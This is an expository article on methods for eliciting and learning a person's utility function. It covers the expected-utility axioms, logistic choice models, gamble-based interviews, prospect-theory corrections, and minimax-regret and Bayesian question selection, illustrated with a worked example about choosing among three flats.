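# Eliciting and learning utility functions from users: methods, assumptions, conflicting requirements and generalisation

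## What it means to learn a person's utility function

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher when a person prefers the outcome more. Economists use such functions to describe how people choose. Software designers use them to choose on a user's behalf, for example which flat to show a tenant, which treatment to suggest to a patient, or which of two draft answers a chatbot should send. Users cannot simply list the numbers in their utility functions, so somebody has to infer the function from what they say, pick, do or write. Researchers call this preference elicitation when it is done by asking questions, and reward learning when the result will train an AI system or steer a robot. In reward learning, the function is usually called a reward function.

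### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A user weakly prefers x to y if they find x at least as desirable as y. Suppose the user can compare any two options in a finite set, and whenever they weakly prefer x to y and y to z, they also weakly prefer x to z. The options can then be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed. Any assignment of numbers that gives better options higher numbers and tied options equal numbers is a utility function for that user. This kind of utility is called ordinal because it represents only the order of the options.

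A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One coin flip is between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the order of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher although nothing about the user has changed.

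A cardinal utility function records the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes, as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these differences with lotteries. For example, if a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, we can offer them a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they have no preference. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1.

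Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when this procedure is legitimate. They put four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, where a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one as good as the other. A tenant who compares a cheap distant flat with a dear near one can always rank them or call them equal.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa ranks tea above cocoa.
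- Continuity: if y lies between x and z, some lottery over x and z is exactly as good as y. There is a chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok.
- Independence: if x is at least as good as y, mixing both with the same chance of the same third thing leaves the order alone. Someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers a half chance of tea, and otherwise nothing, to a half chance of coffee, and otherwise nothing.

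Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Any other function that works equals a·u + b for some constants a and b, with a positive, so the scale and zero point are arbitrary. Bangkok's earlier utility of 0.75, for example, becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. No outcome therefore has an absolute utility, and two people's utilities do not share a unit, even if both people rank everything the same way. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption.

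Each of the conditions can be disputed. Completeness is easy to accept when someone is comparing investment portfolios, but harder when they are comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone trades A for B and B for C, then pays to trade C for A, and ends up where they started with less money. Many people feel that they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars, which would violate continuity, yet they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence seems compelling in the abstract, but people violate it in ways that do not seem foolish.

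If the user's preferences meet the theorem's four conditions, there is one utility function to learn, up to scale and zero point. Otherwise, the best available is a function that approximates those preferences, and somebody has to decide what counts as close enough.

### Three flats and the four parts of a method

Suppose a tenant is choosing among three flats, and a designer has scored each from 0 to 1 on cheapness and on closeness to work. The designer assumes the tenant's utility is w times cheapness plus (1 − w) times closeness, but doesn't know the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1.

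| Flat | Cheapness | Closeness | Utility if w = 0.2 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.525 | 0.27 |

Flat C is best for a tenant whose w is below about 0.41, flat A for one whose w is above about 0.57, and flat B for anyone in between.

Every method of learning a utility function has four parts. The first is a hypothesis space, the set of utility functions the method can consider. For the flats, this is one function for each value of w. The second is a source of evidence, such as the tenant's answer to "A or B?". The third is a response model, an assumption about how a user with a given utility function answers or acts. The fourth is a rule for acting on what the method has learned, such as recommending the flat with the highest average utility over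 the values of w that remain plausible.

Evidence about a person's utility function can come from their behaviour as well as from their answers to questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen laid out. Each option stands for something the robot could do. Switching the robot off, for example, is a choice of the robot's path so far followed by standing still, over the path it was about to take. The instruction "Do not go over the water" is a choice among sentences, each of which stands for the paths that comply with it. The robot can then use the same response model and update its beliefs in the same way as for an ordinary comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations,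 comparisons and the off switch in this way.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to be wrong about an option set nobody observed. If the tenant rents flat B, a designer who believes all three flats were available will conclude, ignoring noise, that w lies between 0.41 and 0.57. But if C had already been taken, the choice shows only that w is below 0.57, and the tenant may have preferred C.

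The rule for acting determines how much there is to learn. A designer who knows that w exceeds 0.57 can recommend A without learning the exact value. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) points out that the best decision usually does not require full knowledge of the user's preferences, partly because the utility of outcomes that cannot occur has no bearing on it. A cautious designer might instead pick the flat whose utility is highest in the worst case over all w (B again, at 0.6), or try to limit regret, the utility lost by taking the recommended option instead of the user's best one. Averaging over candidate functions also requires a convention for scaling them, which the theorem does not supply. Each candidate's scale is arbitrary, and doubling it would double that candidate's contribution to the average. For the flats, the convention is that the two weights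 add up to one.

### The logistic response model

The simplest response model is that the user always picks the option with the higher utility. Real users do not. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent only about 75–85% of the time on average. The usual remedy is to make the choice a matter of probability:

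P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

If x and the alternative have equal utility, the user picks x half the time. If x's utility is higher by 1, the probability of picking x is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. This is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it is widely used to train language models on human judgements.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial derivation of the logistic formula. The derivation assumes that, when choosing, the user perceives each option's utility plus a random error and picks the option with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly. Chen and Liu attribute the errors to causes such as limited attention, passing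 moods and misread questions.

Only differences in utility enter the logistic formula, so adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. As Zeng and colleagues note, comparisons therefore don't determine a unique utility function until one fixes the value of a reference option. The formula can also multiply each difference by a sensitivity β. A user with a large β nearly always picks the better option, while a user with β = 0 chooses at random. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability the same, so choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences from consistent answering. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure the strength of a preference by the risks a person will take for it. In the logistic model, the measure is how consistently the person chooses, and the two measures may not agree. Chen and Liu assume that they do by putting expected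 utility inside the logistic formula.

How much hangs on β is plain from the flats. Suppose the designer considers only three values of w, finds them equally likely, and hears the tenant choose A over B. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the probability of that answer and rescales:

| w | Best flat | Belief before | Belief after, β = 1 | Belief after, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | C | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
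| 0.5 | B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | A | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Before the tenant answers, B has the highest average utility. If the designer assumes β = 10, the answer raises A's average to 0.68, above B's 0.60, and the designer recommends A instead. If the designer assumes β = 1, the answer raises A's average only to 0.57, and the designer still recommends B, even though the tenant has just chosen A over it. The tenant's answer is the same in both cases, so the recommendations differ only because of the designer's assumption about how steady the tenant's choices are.

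When extended to three or more options, the logistic model implies that the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what else is available. Suppose a tenant is equally drawn to flats A and C, and a second flat identical to A becomes available. Under the model, the probability of choosing C falls from a half to a third, but most people would expect it to stay at a half, with the two identical flats splitting the rest. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) object that this assumption collapses everyone's preferences into one universal utility function, and they study a model that avoids it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and denies that people are "noisily rational" at all. It favours models of a person doing the best they can with limited time and thought. This objection matters most when errors are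 systematic. Random errors average out over many answers, but a bias does not, and a method whose response model does not account for the bias will record it as something the user wants.

### Four troubles that look alike

When a recommendation goes wrong, people tend to say the user was unclear. "Unclear" can mean four different things, each of which needs different treatment.

A missing detail is something relevant that the user has not yet said. A tenant who has only chosen B over C has shown that w is above 0.41, so either A or B could still be the tenant's preferred option. The answer is correct, but one more question would help to decide between them.

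A random slip is an answer that accidentally contradicts the user's preference. With β = 10, a tenant whose w is 0.8 will name B over A about 17% of the time. Repeating the question helps correct such slips, because the tenant will name A most of the time.

Answers are inconsistent when no single utility function in the hypothesis space can reproduce them all exactly. Suppose the tenant always says that A beats B and that C beats B. The first answer requires w to be above 0.57 and the second requires it to be below 0.41. This contradiction comes from the hypothesis space, since both answers fit someone who dislikes compromises and wants a flat that is very good in one respect. If the designer squared the scores before weighting them, w = 0.5 would give A 0.43, B 0.36 and C 0.46, which fits both answers. But if the tenant preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function of any shape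 would fit.

A method with a noisy response model can miss this, because such a model gives every set of answers some probability. If the original weighted sum is fitted to the answers of the tenant who always rejects B, with β held at 10, the best estimate of w is about 0.45, and at that weight B ranks first. Chen and Liu also distinguish response error from a utility that varies with circumstances. A tenant who cares about rent at the end of the month and about the commute in January will look inconsistent to anyone who does not record the date, even if the tenant makes no errors.

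Conflicting requirements are demands that no available option satisfies together. The tenant wants at least 0.8 on cheapness and at least 0.8 on closeness, and none of the three flats has both. This conflict can exist even if the designer knows w perfectly and the tenant has answered every question carefully. A fourth flat at (0.85, 0.85) would meet both demands, but by asking more questions about A, B and C, the designer can learn at most which demand the tenant would give up first.

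### Inside and outside the range of the evidence

A designer who has settled on a value of w will want to use it on flats the tenant has never seen. Interpolation means applying a learned utility function within the range of cases it was learned from, such as scoring a new flat at (0.5, 0.62), which lies among A, B and C. Extrapolation means applying the function outside that range. For example, a flat at (1.0, 0.0) costs next to nothing and is two hours from work. With w = 0.7, its weighted sum is 0.70, just above A's 0.69. The evidence doesn't show whether the tenant would agree, because it includes no flat that scored below 0.2 on closeness, and a commute may go from tiresome to impossible somewhere between 0.2 and 0.

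Interpolation is safer than extrapolation, but it can still fail. A designer who asked only about A and C, and then scored B by the weighted sum, would have misjudged B for the tenant who dislikes compromises, even though B lies between the other two on both scores. Some new cases also differ in a respect that nobody scored. If flats are scored only on cheapness and closeness, a damp flat and a dry one at the same rent on the same street get the same overall score.

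## Asking about gambles and trade-offs

When the traveller valued Bangkok by naming a chance of Cardiff, they were answering a standard gamble, one of the questions that decision analysts use to measure utility. Questions about gambles suit this purpose because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are by definition the numbers that account for choices between gambles. Having people rate each outcome from 0 to 100 may seem simpler, but as Wakker and Deneffe point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), nothing guarantees that these ratings are the right numbers to average when evaluating a gamble. A person could rank every gamble by expected utility and still give ratings that bunch the good outcomes closer together than their utilities do.

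### Three ways to ask about money

Suppose a user is considering investments that could return anything from £400 to £3,600. An analyst sets the utility of £400 at 0 and that of £3,600 at 1, and wants to find the utilities of the amounts in between. Unknown to the analyst, the user's utility rises linearly with the square root of the money. £1,600 therefore has a utility of 0.5, because its square root, 40, is halfway between 20 and 60, the square roots of 400 and 3,600.

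In the standard gamble, or probability equivalent, the analyst fixes the sums and varies the probability. The user is offered either £1,600 for certain or a gamble that pays £3,600 with probability p and £400 otherwise. As with Bangkok, the p that leaves the user indifferent is the utility of the sure option. This user is indifferent at p = 0.5 for £1,600, 0.25 for £900 and 0.75 for £2,500.

In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst fixes the gamble and looks for the sure sum that the user considers equally good. The user says that a certain £1,600 is as good as an even chance of £3,600 or £400, so the analyst gives £1,600 a utility of 0.5. The user then equates an even chance of £1,600 or £400 with £900, which gets a utility of 0.25, and an even chance of £3,600 or £1,600 with £2,500, which gets 0.75. Even chances are easy to picture, but an error in the first answer carries over into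 the other two.

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method compares two bets on the same coin, rather than a bet and a sure sum. One bet pays £400 on heads and £100 on tails. The other pays nothing on tails, and the user says how much it must pay on heads to be equally good. If the user says £900, the analyst replaces the £400 with £900 and asks again. Further rounds might give £1,600, £2,500 and £3,600. Each increase on heads makes up for losing the same £100 on tails, so each adds the same utility. The five sums from £400 to £3,600 therefore get the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

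So a user who obeys expected utility and makes no errors gives the same curve under all three methods.

### When people distort probabilities

Most people do not take probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people really choose under risk, replaces each probability p by a decision weight w(p). In 1992 they proposed

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

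and estimated δ at 0.61 for gains. Small probabilities then get too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. An even chance gets a weight of 0.42.

Suppose our user weights probabilities like this. An even chance of £3,600 or £400 is now worth 0.42 × 60 + 0.58 × 20 = 36.8 on the square-root scale, the same as £1,354 for certain. The analyst records a utility of 0.5 for £1,354, when its true utility is 0.42. In the standard gamble, the user demands a chance of about 0.65 of winning the £3,600 before giving up £1,600, so the analyst records a utility of 0.65 for £1,600, when its true utility is 0.5. Both methods make the user's utility curve look more sharply bent than it is.

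The trade-off method gets the curve right anyway. Write s for whatever weight the user gives to heads, x₀ for the starting £400, and x₁ and x₂ for the user's first two answers. Being indifferent in the first question means

s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)·u(£0) = s·u(x₀) + (1 − s)·u(£100)

which rearranges to

s·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − s)·[u(£100) − u(£0)].

The second question gives the same equation, except that x₂ and x₁ replace x₁ and x₀ on the left. The two left-hand sides are therefore equal, and the weight s cancels to leave u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀). With s = 0.42, the user names £1,143, £2,268 and £3,773 instead of £900, £1,600 and £2,500. The square roots of the new answers are 33.8, 47.6 and 61.4, which are still evenly spaced from 20.

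The derivation only requires that s is above zero and stays the same across questions. The analyst doesn't have to know the probability, so the coin can be replaced by a real event, such as the market going up, or even by the word "probably". In prospect theory, the weight on heads also depends on whether heads gives the better or the worse result, and on whether the sums are gains or losses. To keep s the same, the two tails payments must both lie below the sums being measured, as £0 and £100 do here, or both above them, and the measured sums must be all gains or all losses.

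The method requires one extra question, and comparing two gambles is harder than comparing a gamble with a sure thing. Each answer also builds on earlier ones, so errors carry forward. If the errors are independent and of similar size, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth sum to be three times that in the first. Subjects can also answer lazily by adding the same amount every time, as 16 of their 81 subjects did. An analyst cannot tell such a person from one whose utility for money really is a straight line. One check is to change the tails payments and see whether the subject gives the same sums.

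### Outcomes with several attributes

Flats and cars differ in several attributes, and the number of possible outcomes grows quickly with each added attribute. Ten attributes with five levels each make 9,765,625 combinations. After setting the utility of the best to 1 and the worst to 0, the analyst still has 9,765,623 utilities to ask about.

The usual way out is an additive utility function, which scores each attribute separately and adds up the weighted scores. The tenant's w times cheapness plus (1 − w) times closeness was one. Boutilier, in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of computer science lecture slides, gives this example for a car:

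| Attribute | Local values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | red 1, blue 0.7, grey 0 | 0.2 |
| Body | two-door 1, four-door 0.8, hatchback 0.2, estate 0 | 0.3 |
| Power | 350 hp 1, 280 hp 0.7, 150 hp 0 | 0.5 |

A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

The interview has two stages. To get the local values, the analyst asks the user about small standard gambles that vary one attribute and leave the rest of the car unchanged, such as blue for certain against red with probability p and grey otherwise. To get the weights, the analyst starts from the worst car, a grey estate with 150 horsepower, and improves one attribute from its worst level to its best. Raising the power to 350 horsepower, for example, gives a car whose utility equals the weight on power. The user compares this car with a gamble between the best car and the worst, and is indifferent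 when the chance of the best is 0.5, so the weight on power is 0.5.

Analysts call these swing weights because each one measures the value of a swing from worst to best. The weight therefore depends on how far apart the worst and best are. If every car on offer had between 270 and 280 horsepower, power should get a small weight even from someone who loves fast cars. Asking "how important is power to you?" does not produce a usable weight because the question doesn't specify the range.

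For ten attributes with five levels each, the additive interview needs three local values per attribute, since the values of the best and worst levels are fixed, and nine weights, since the tenth follows from the others. That makes 39 numbers, instead of one for each of the nearly ten million combinations of levels.

The saving depends on the assumption that the tenant's utility function is additive, which the analyst can test by offering the tenant two lotteries on a fair coin. The first gives a cheap flat near work on heads and an expensive flat far away on tails. The second gives a cheap flat far away on heads and an expensive flat near work on tails. Both give an even chance of low rent and an even chance of a short commute, so a tenant with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. A tenant who can tolerate high rent or a long commute, but not both, will prefer the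 second.

Boutilier shows that an additive function exists exactly when the user is indifferent between all pairs of lotteries that match attribute by attribute in this way. The hard half of the proof is short. Let c be cheapness and d closeness, and pick any reference flat (c\*, d\*). Indifference means that

½u(c, d) + ½u(c\*, d\*) = ½u(c, d\*) + ½u(c\*, d)

and therefore

u(c, d) = u(c, d\*) + u(c\*, d) − u(c\*, d\*).

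On the right-hand side, one term depends only on cheapness, another only on closeness, and the last is a constant, so the utility is a sum of separate scores. The scores need not be linear. The tenant who disliked compromises still had an additive utility function, because the sum of the squared scores fit their answers.

Some preferences fail the test. For example, a buyer may prefer red on a two-door car but blue on a four-door one, which a table that scores colour alone cannot express. A generalised additive model can express it by adding up scores for small overlapping groups of attributes. Boutilier's example has one table for colour and doors and another for power and doors. In the first, a red two-door scores 1 and a blue one 0.4, while a blue four-door scores 0.9 and a red one 0.6. If the ten five-level attributes form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, the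 analyst needs 183 numbers, nearly five times as many as the additive model requires but still a tiny fraction of the full list.

The questions also become harder to ask. Because both tables include doors, the analyst can add any amount to all the two-door entries in one table and subtract it from all the two-door entries in the other without changing the utility of any car. The first table alone therefore does not determine how good a red two-door is compared with a red four-door. When asking about colour and doors, the analyst has to hold power fixed at a stated level.

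All these interviews require precise numbers, and few people can say whether they are indifferent at 0.67 or at 0.72. It is easier to fix p and ask only whether the user prefers the gamble. The answer gives an upper or lower bound on the utility. Adaptive questioning addresses the problem of choosing which bounds to ask for.

### Methods that should agree and do not

A good way to test these interviews is to ask the same person for the same utility in two ways. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) did this in four experiments covering gains and losses. Each subject gave a certainty equivalent and later answered a standard gamble built from that answer, or did the two in the opposite order. In our example, the user says that £1,354 is as good as an even chance of £3,600 or £400. The interviewer would later ask what chance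 of £3,600 makes the gamble as good as £1,354. The answer should again be one half, even if the user distorts probabilities, since the same distortion applies both times.

All four experiments found serious inconsistencies. Random error could produce some bias, but not the pattern that Hershey and Schoemaker observed. They favoured the explanation that people shift their reference point, the outcome from which they count gains and losses. In a standard gamble the sure sum stays fixed, so people may come to treat it as already theirs and see the gamble as a chance to win £2,246 or lose £954. People tend to feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size (loss aversion). In one experiment that Boutilier describes, people who had been given a mug wanted a median of $5.79 to sell it, while people without one offered $2.25. A user who feels this way about £1,354 will demand better odds before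 risking it, and the analyst will record too high a utility for it.

Wakker and Deneffe measured the gap in their experiments. In one, 41 subjects imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between operations that would leave them different numbers of years to live. Their trade-off answers, starting from 6 years, averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Certainty equivalents for the middle three points were lower, at 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years. The 20 subjects who also answered standard gambles gave average probabilities of 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88, whereas their trade-off answers implied 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For money, the standard gamble probabilities were closer to the implied values, at 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79. The trade-off questions always came first and the standard gambles last, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the gap.

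McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, found that, even within a single method, the utility function depends on the probability the analyst uses. Our distorting user shows how this can happen. If the analyst looks for the sum with utility 0.75 by offering a three-quarters chance of £3,600, the user names about £1,830. If the analyst looks for the same sum by halving twice with even chances, the user names about £2,170.

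Their remedy was to compare lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure amounts, because people seem especially drawn to certainty. The user might name the chance q of £3,600 that is as attractive as an even chance of £1,600, with £400 otherwise in both cases. Under expected utility, the utility of £1,600 is then 2q. However, avoiding certainty does not by itself remove the distortion of probabilities. With the 1992 weights, our user would name a q of about 0.13, and the analyst would record a utility of 0.26 for a sum whose true utility is 0.5.

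Health economists have used chaining to test whether the standard gamble gives consistent answers. Suppose a patient is indifferent between 20 more years of life for certain and a treatment that gives 40 years with probability p and immediate death otherwise. For 10 years for certain, the matching probability is q. If the treatment's bad outcome is 10 years instead of death, the matching probability for 20 years is r. Consistency requires p = r + (1 − r)q. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, tested this with 30 people, mostly students. The median value of 20 years was 0.90 when he asked directly and 0.96 when he derived it from the chained gamble. The corresponding difference in r is larger. With the study's medians of p = 0.90 and q = 0.75, r should be 0.60, but a chained value of 0.96 requires an r of 0.84.

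Three of Oliver's four comparisons that replaced death with a milder failure showed significant gaps, but none of the three that changed only the good result did. This fits the idea that people react strongly to the worst possible outcome, almost regardless of what it is.

### Correcting the answers

If the distortions are regular, an analyst can try to undo them by changing the response model, keeping the answers but dropping the assumption that expected utility produced them. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) derived corrections for the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

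Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, set a harder test with five methods. Sixty-five economics students attended five sessions at least a week apart and valued two states of ill health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. The table covers the milder state lasting 24 years, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. Death is the bad outcome in every gamble. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas to the median answers, counting each year of life as equally valuable.

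| Question | Median answer | Utility under expected utility | Utility after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ill years for certain, or what chance of 24 healthy years? | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| How many ill years for certain match that same gamble? | 27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 24 ill years for certain, or that same chance of how many healthy years? | 28 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 35% chance of 24 ill years, or what chance of 24 healthy years? | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
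| 35% chance of 24 ill years, or 35% chance of how many healthy years? | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without correction, the values for this illness range from 0.46 to 0.79, so a cure would look more than twice as valuable under one question as under another. The largest gap in the study was 0.39.

For the standard gamble, the correction takes the certain outcome as the reference point. With H as the utility of the ill health, the treatment offers a gain of 1 − H and threatens a loss of H. Indifference means that the weighted gain balances the weighted loss:

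w⁺(p)·(1 − H) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·H

so that

H = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)].

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman put λ at 2.25. For p = 0.68, the weights are 0.52 and 0.34, and H is 0.40.

After this correction, four of the five values in the table fall between 0.40 and 0.47, but the fourth question now gives 0.70, which is worse than before. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute this to the standard weighting curve, which assumes that people exaggerate probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20 more than these students seem to have done. Across both illnesses and all three durations, there were 60 pairs of methods to compare. Under expected utility, 44 pairs differed significantly, compared with 33 under prospect theory with the standard parameters. With parameters fitted to each student, only 15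 differed, but that figure overstates the theory's success because the fitting procedure chose the parameters that made the five methods agree best.

The correction relies on several assumptions about things that nobody observed directly. Bleichrodt and colleagues assumed that people's reference point is the certain outcome in the standard gamble but death in the certainty equivalent, and other reference points fitted worse. The correction also assumes that a state of health has the same value per year however long it lasts, apart from a common curve for length of life. The evidence for this was mixed, as the median probability in the standard gamble rose from 0.58 for 13 years to 0.72 for 38 years. Finally, it uses the same standard parameters for everyone, although the fitted values of λ varied widely between students.

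Studies disagree about how much of prospect theory an analyst should use. When Oliver corrected the answers for loss aversion alone, only one of his seven comparisons still showed a significant gap, compared with three when he made no correction and three when he made the full one. With 30 people, though, a study can easily miss a gap. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility does well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of subjects, and they reject prospect theory's account of probability weighting. In prospect theory's favour, Abdellaoui (2008) reports that utilities measured under it did not depend on the probability used, whereas McCord and de Neufville had found that utilities measured by the older methods did. Some researchers argue that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small, in which case a single λ would not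 carry over from one setting to another. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, dispute that it disappears.

Agreement between methods is also limited evidence that they are correct. As Bleichrodt and colleagues say, there is no gold standard for utility, so five methods could converge on a number that doesn't reflect what the person wants. The correction treats loss aversion as a mistake to remove. For a patient who would be tormented by having gambled away ten good years, the extra weight on the loss may be part of what they care about, and the formula would remove it anyway. Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather have the analyst resolve the inconsistency with the person. They offer the formulas for cases where nobody has the time or training to do that, which they say is common in medicine.

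## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

A system that only has to recommend one option can usually stop asking questions long before it knows the whole utility function, and it can ignore outcomes that cannot occur. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) adds that the system can skip questions about any option that is worse than some other option under every utility function still possible, and that it can stop when finding a better recommendation would take more of the user's effort than it is worth. For the three flats, the designer only needs to know which of three ranges w falls in, and two comparisons are always enough to find out.

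There are two main ways to act on partial knowledge of a user's utility function. Regret-based methods keep every utility function that fits the user's answers and guard against the worst case among them. Bayesian methods give each utility function a probability and choose using the probability-weighted average.

### Limiting the worst-case regret

Call the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers U. The worst-case regret of recommending option x is the most the user could lose by it:

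MR(x) = max [u(y) − u(x)], over every u in U and every available option y.

The system recommends the option for which this number is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. For the flats, regret is greatest at one end of the range of w, so the designer only has to check the two ends. If w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst case for flat B is a tenant with w = 0, who cares only about closeness and gets 0.60 from B instead of 0.95 from C, so B's worst-case regret is 0.35.

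| Flat | Worst-case regret before any answer | After "B over C" | After "C over B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Before asking anything, the designer recommends B. If the tenant then says that B is better than C, w must be at least 0.412, and the recommendation changes to A, which the tenant has not mentioned. B's utility could still be as much as 0.30 below that of the best flat, if w = 1, whereas A's is at most 0.11 below for any remaining value of w. If the tenant prefers C to B, C is certainly the best flat and the designer can stop asking questions.

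Boutilier and colleagues had most success choosing questions with what they call the current solution strategy. It concentrates on the option the system would recommend now and the option that accounts for that recommendation's worst-case regret. At the start these are B and C, so the designer asks the tenant to compare them. In the published experiments, the system instead picked the score with the widest remaining range from those that make up the two options' utilities, and used a gamble to ask whether that score lay above the midpoint of its range.

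"A or C?" is a better first question about the flats than "B or C?", because it leaves a worst-case regret of 0.06 whichever way the tenant answers. To find it, the designer has to work through both answers to every possible question, which Boutilier and colleagues could do only in small problems. On those problems, the current solution strategy did nearly as well as this full search.

Judging each question by its less helpful answer can also fail in larger problems, where every question may have one answer that leaves the worst-case regret unchanged. The rule then gives no reason to ask any of them. Wang and Boutilier tested it in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, using simulated auctions in which software bids for three goods. It stopped after at most five questions, when users were still losing 0.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that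 weighted the two answers by their probabilities brought the average loss below 0.1 in five questions and close to zero within 20. The guaranteed limit on the loss fell more slowly, taking up to 20 questions to drop below 0.1. This method uses the probabilities only to choose questions and still bases its recommendation on the worst case, so inaccurate probabilities waste questions but do not weaken the guarantee.

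Boutilier and colleagues also tested much larger problems. In one, the user chose among about 62 billion rental-car configurations described by 26 attributes. Worst-case regret started at 18% of the best car's utility, fell below 2% after 80 questions, and was almost zero after 160. For houses, with 48 million configurations, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. A competing rule always halved the widest range anywhere in the utility function. This rule has a proven guarantee on how fast regret falls, but it did much worse in practice because it asked about combinations of features that no available product had.

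Eighty questions is a lot for someone hiring a car, though perhaps not for a company buying a factory. The simulated users also answered every question correctly.

### Averaging over likely users

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) developed the Bayesian approach for women deciding whether to have prenatal tests, which could detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage. Doctors recommended the tests to all women over 35, although women differ in how they feel about each outcome. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study and used it as the starting belief about each new patient's utility function.

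Let P(u) be the current probability that the user's utility function is u. The expected utility of an option x is its average over all the candidates:

EU(x, P) = Σ P(u)·u(x).

Write V(P) for the expected utility of the best option under P, which is what the user can expect if the system stops now. Suppose the system instead asks a query q. The response model gives the chance P(r | q, u) that a user with utility function u answers r. Averaging this over u gives the overall chance of that answer, P(r | q). Bayes' rule then gives the belief after hearing it:

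Pᵣ(u) = P(r | q, u)·P(u) / P(r | q).

The system would now recommend the best option under Pᵣ, with expected utility V(Pᵣ). It doesn't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages over them. The value of information is the improvement this brings:

VOI(q) = Σ P(r | q)·V(Pᵣ) − V(P), summing over the possible answers r.

The expected value of an answer can't be negative, because the system could always ignore the answer and recommend what it would have recommended without it. The value is zero when the same option remains best whatever the user answers.

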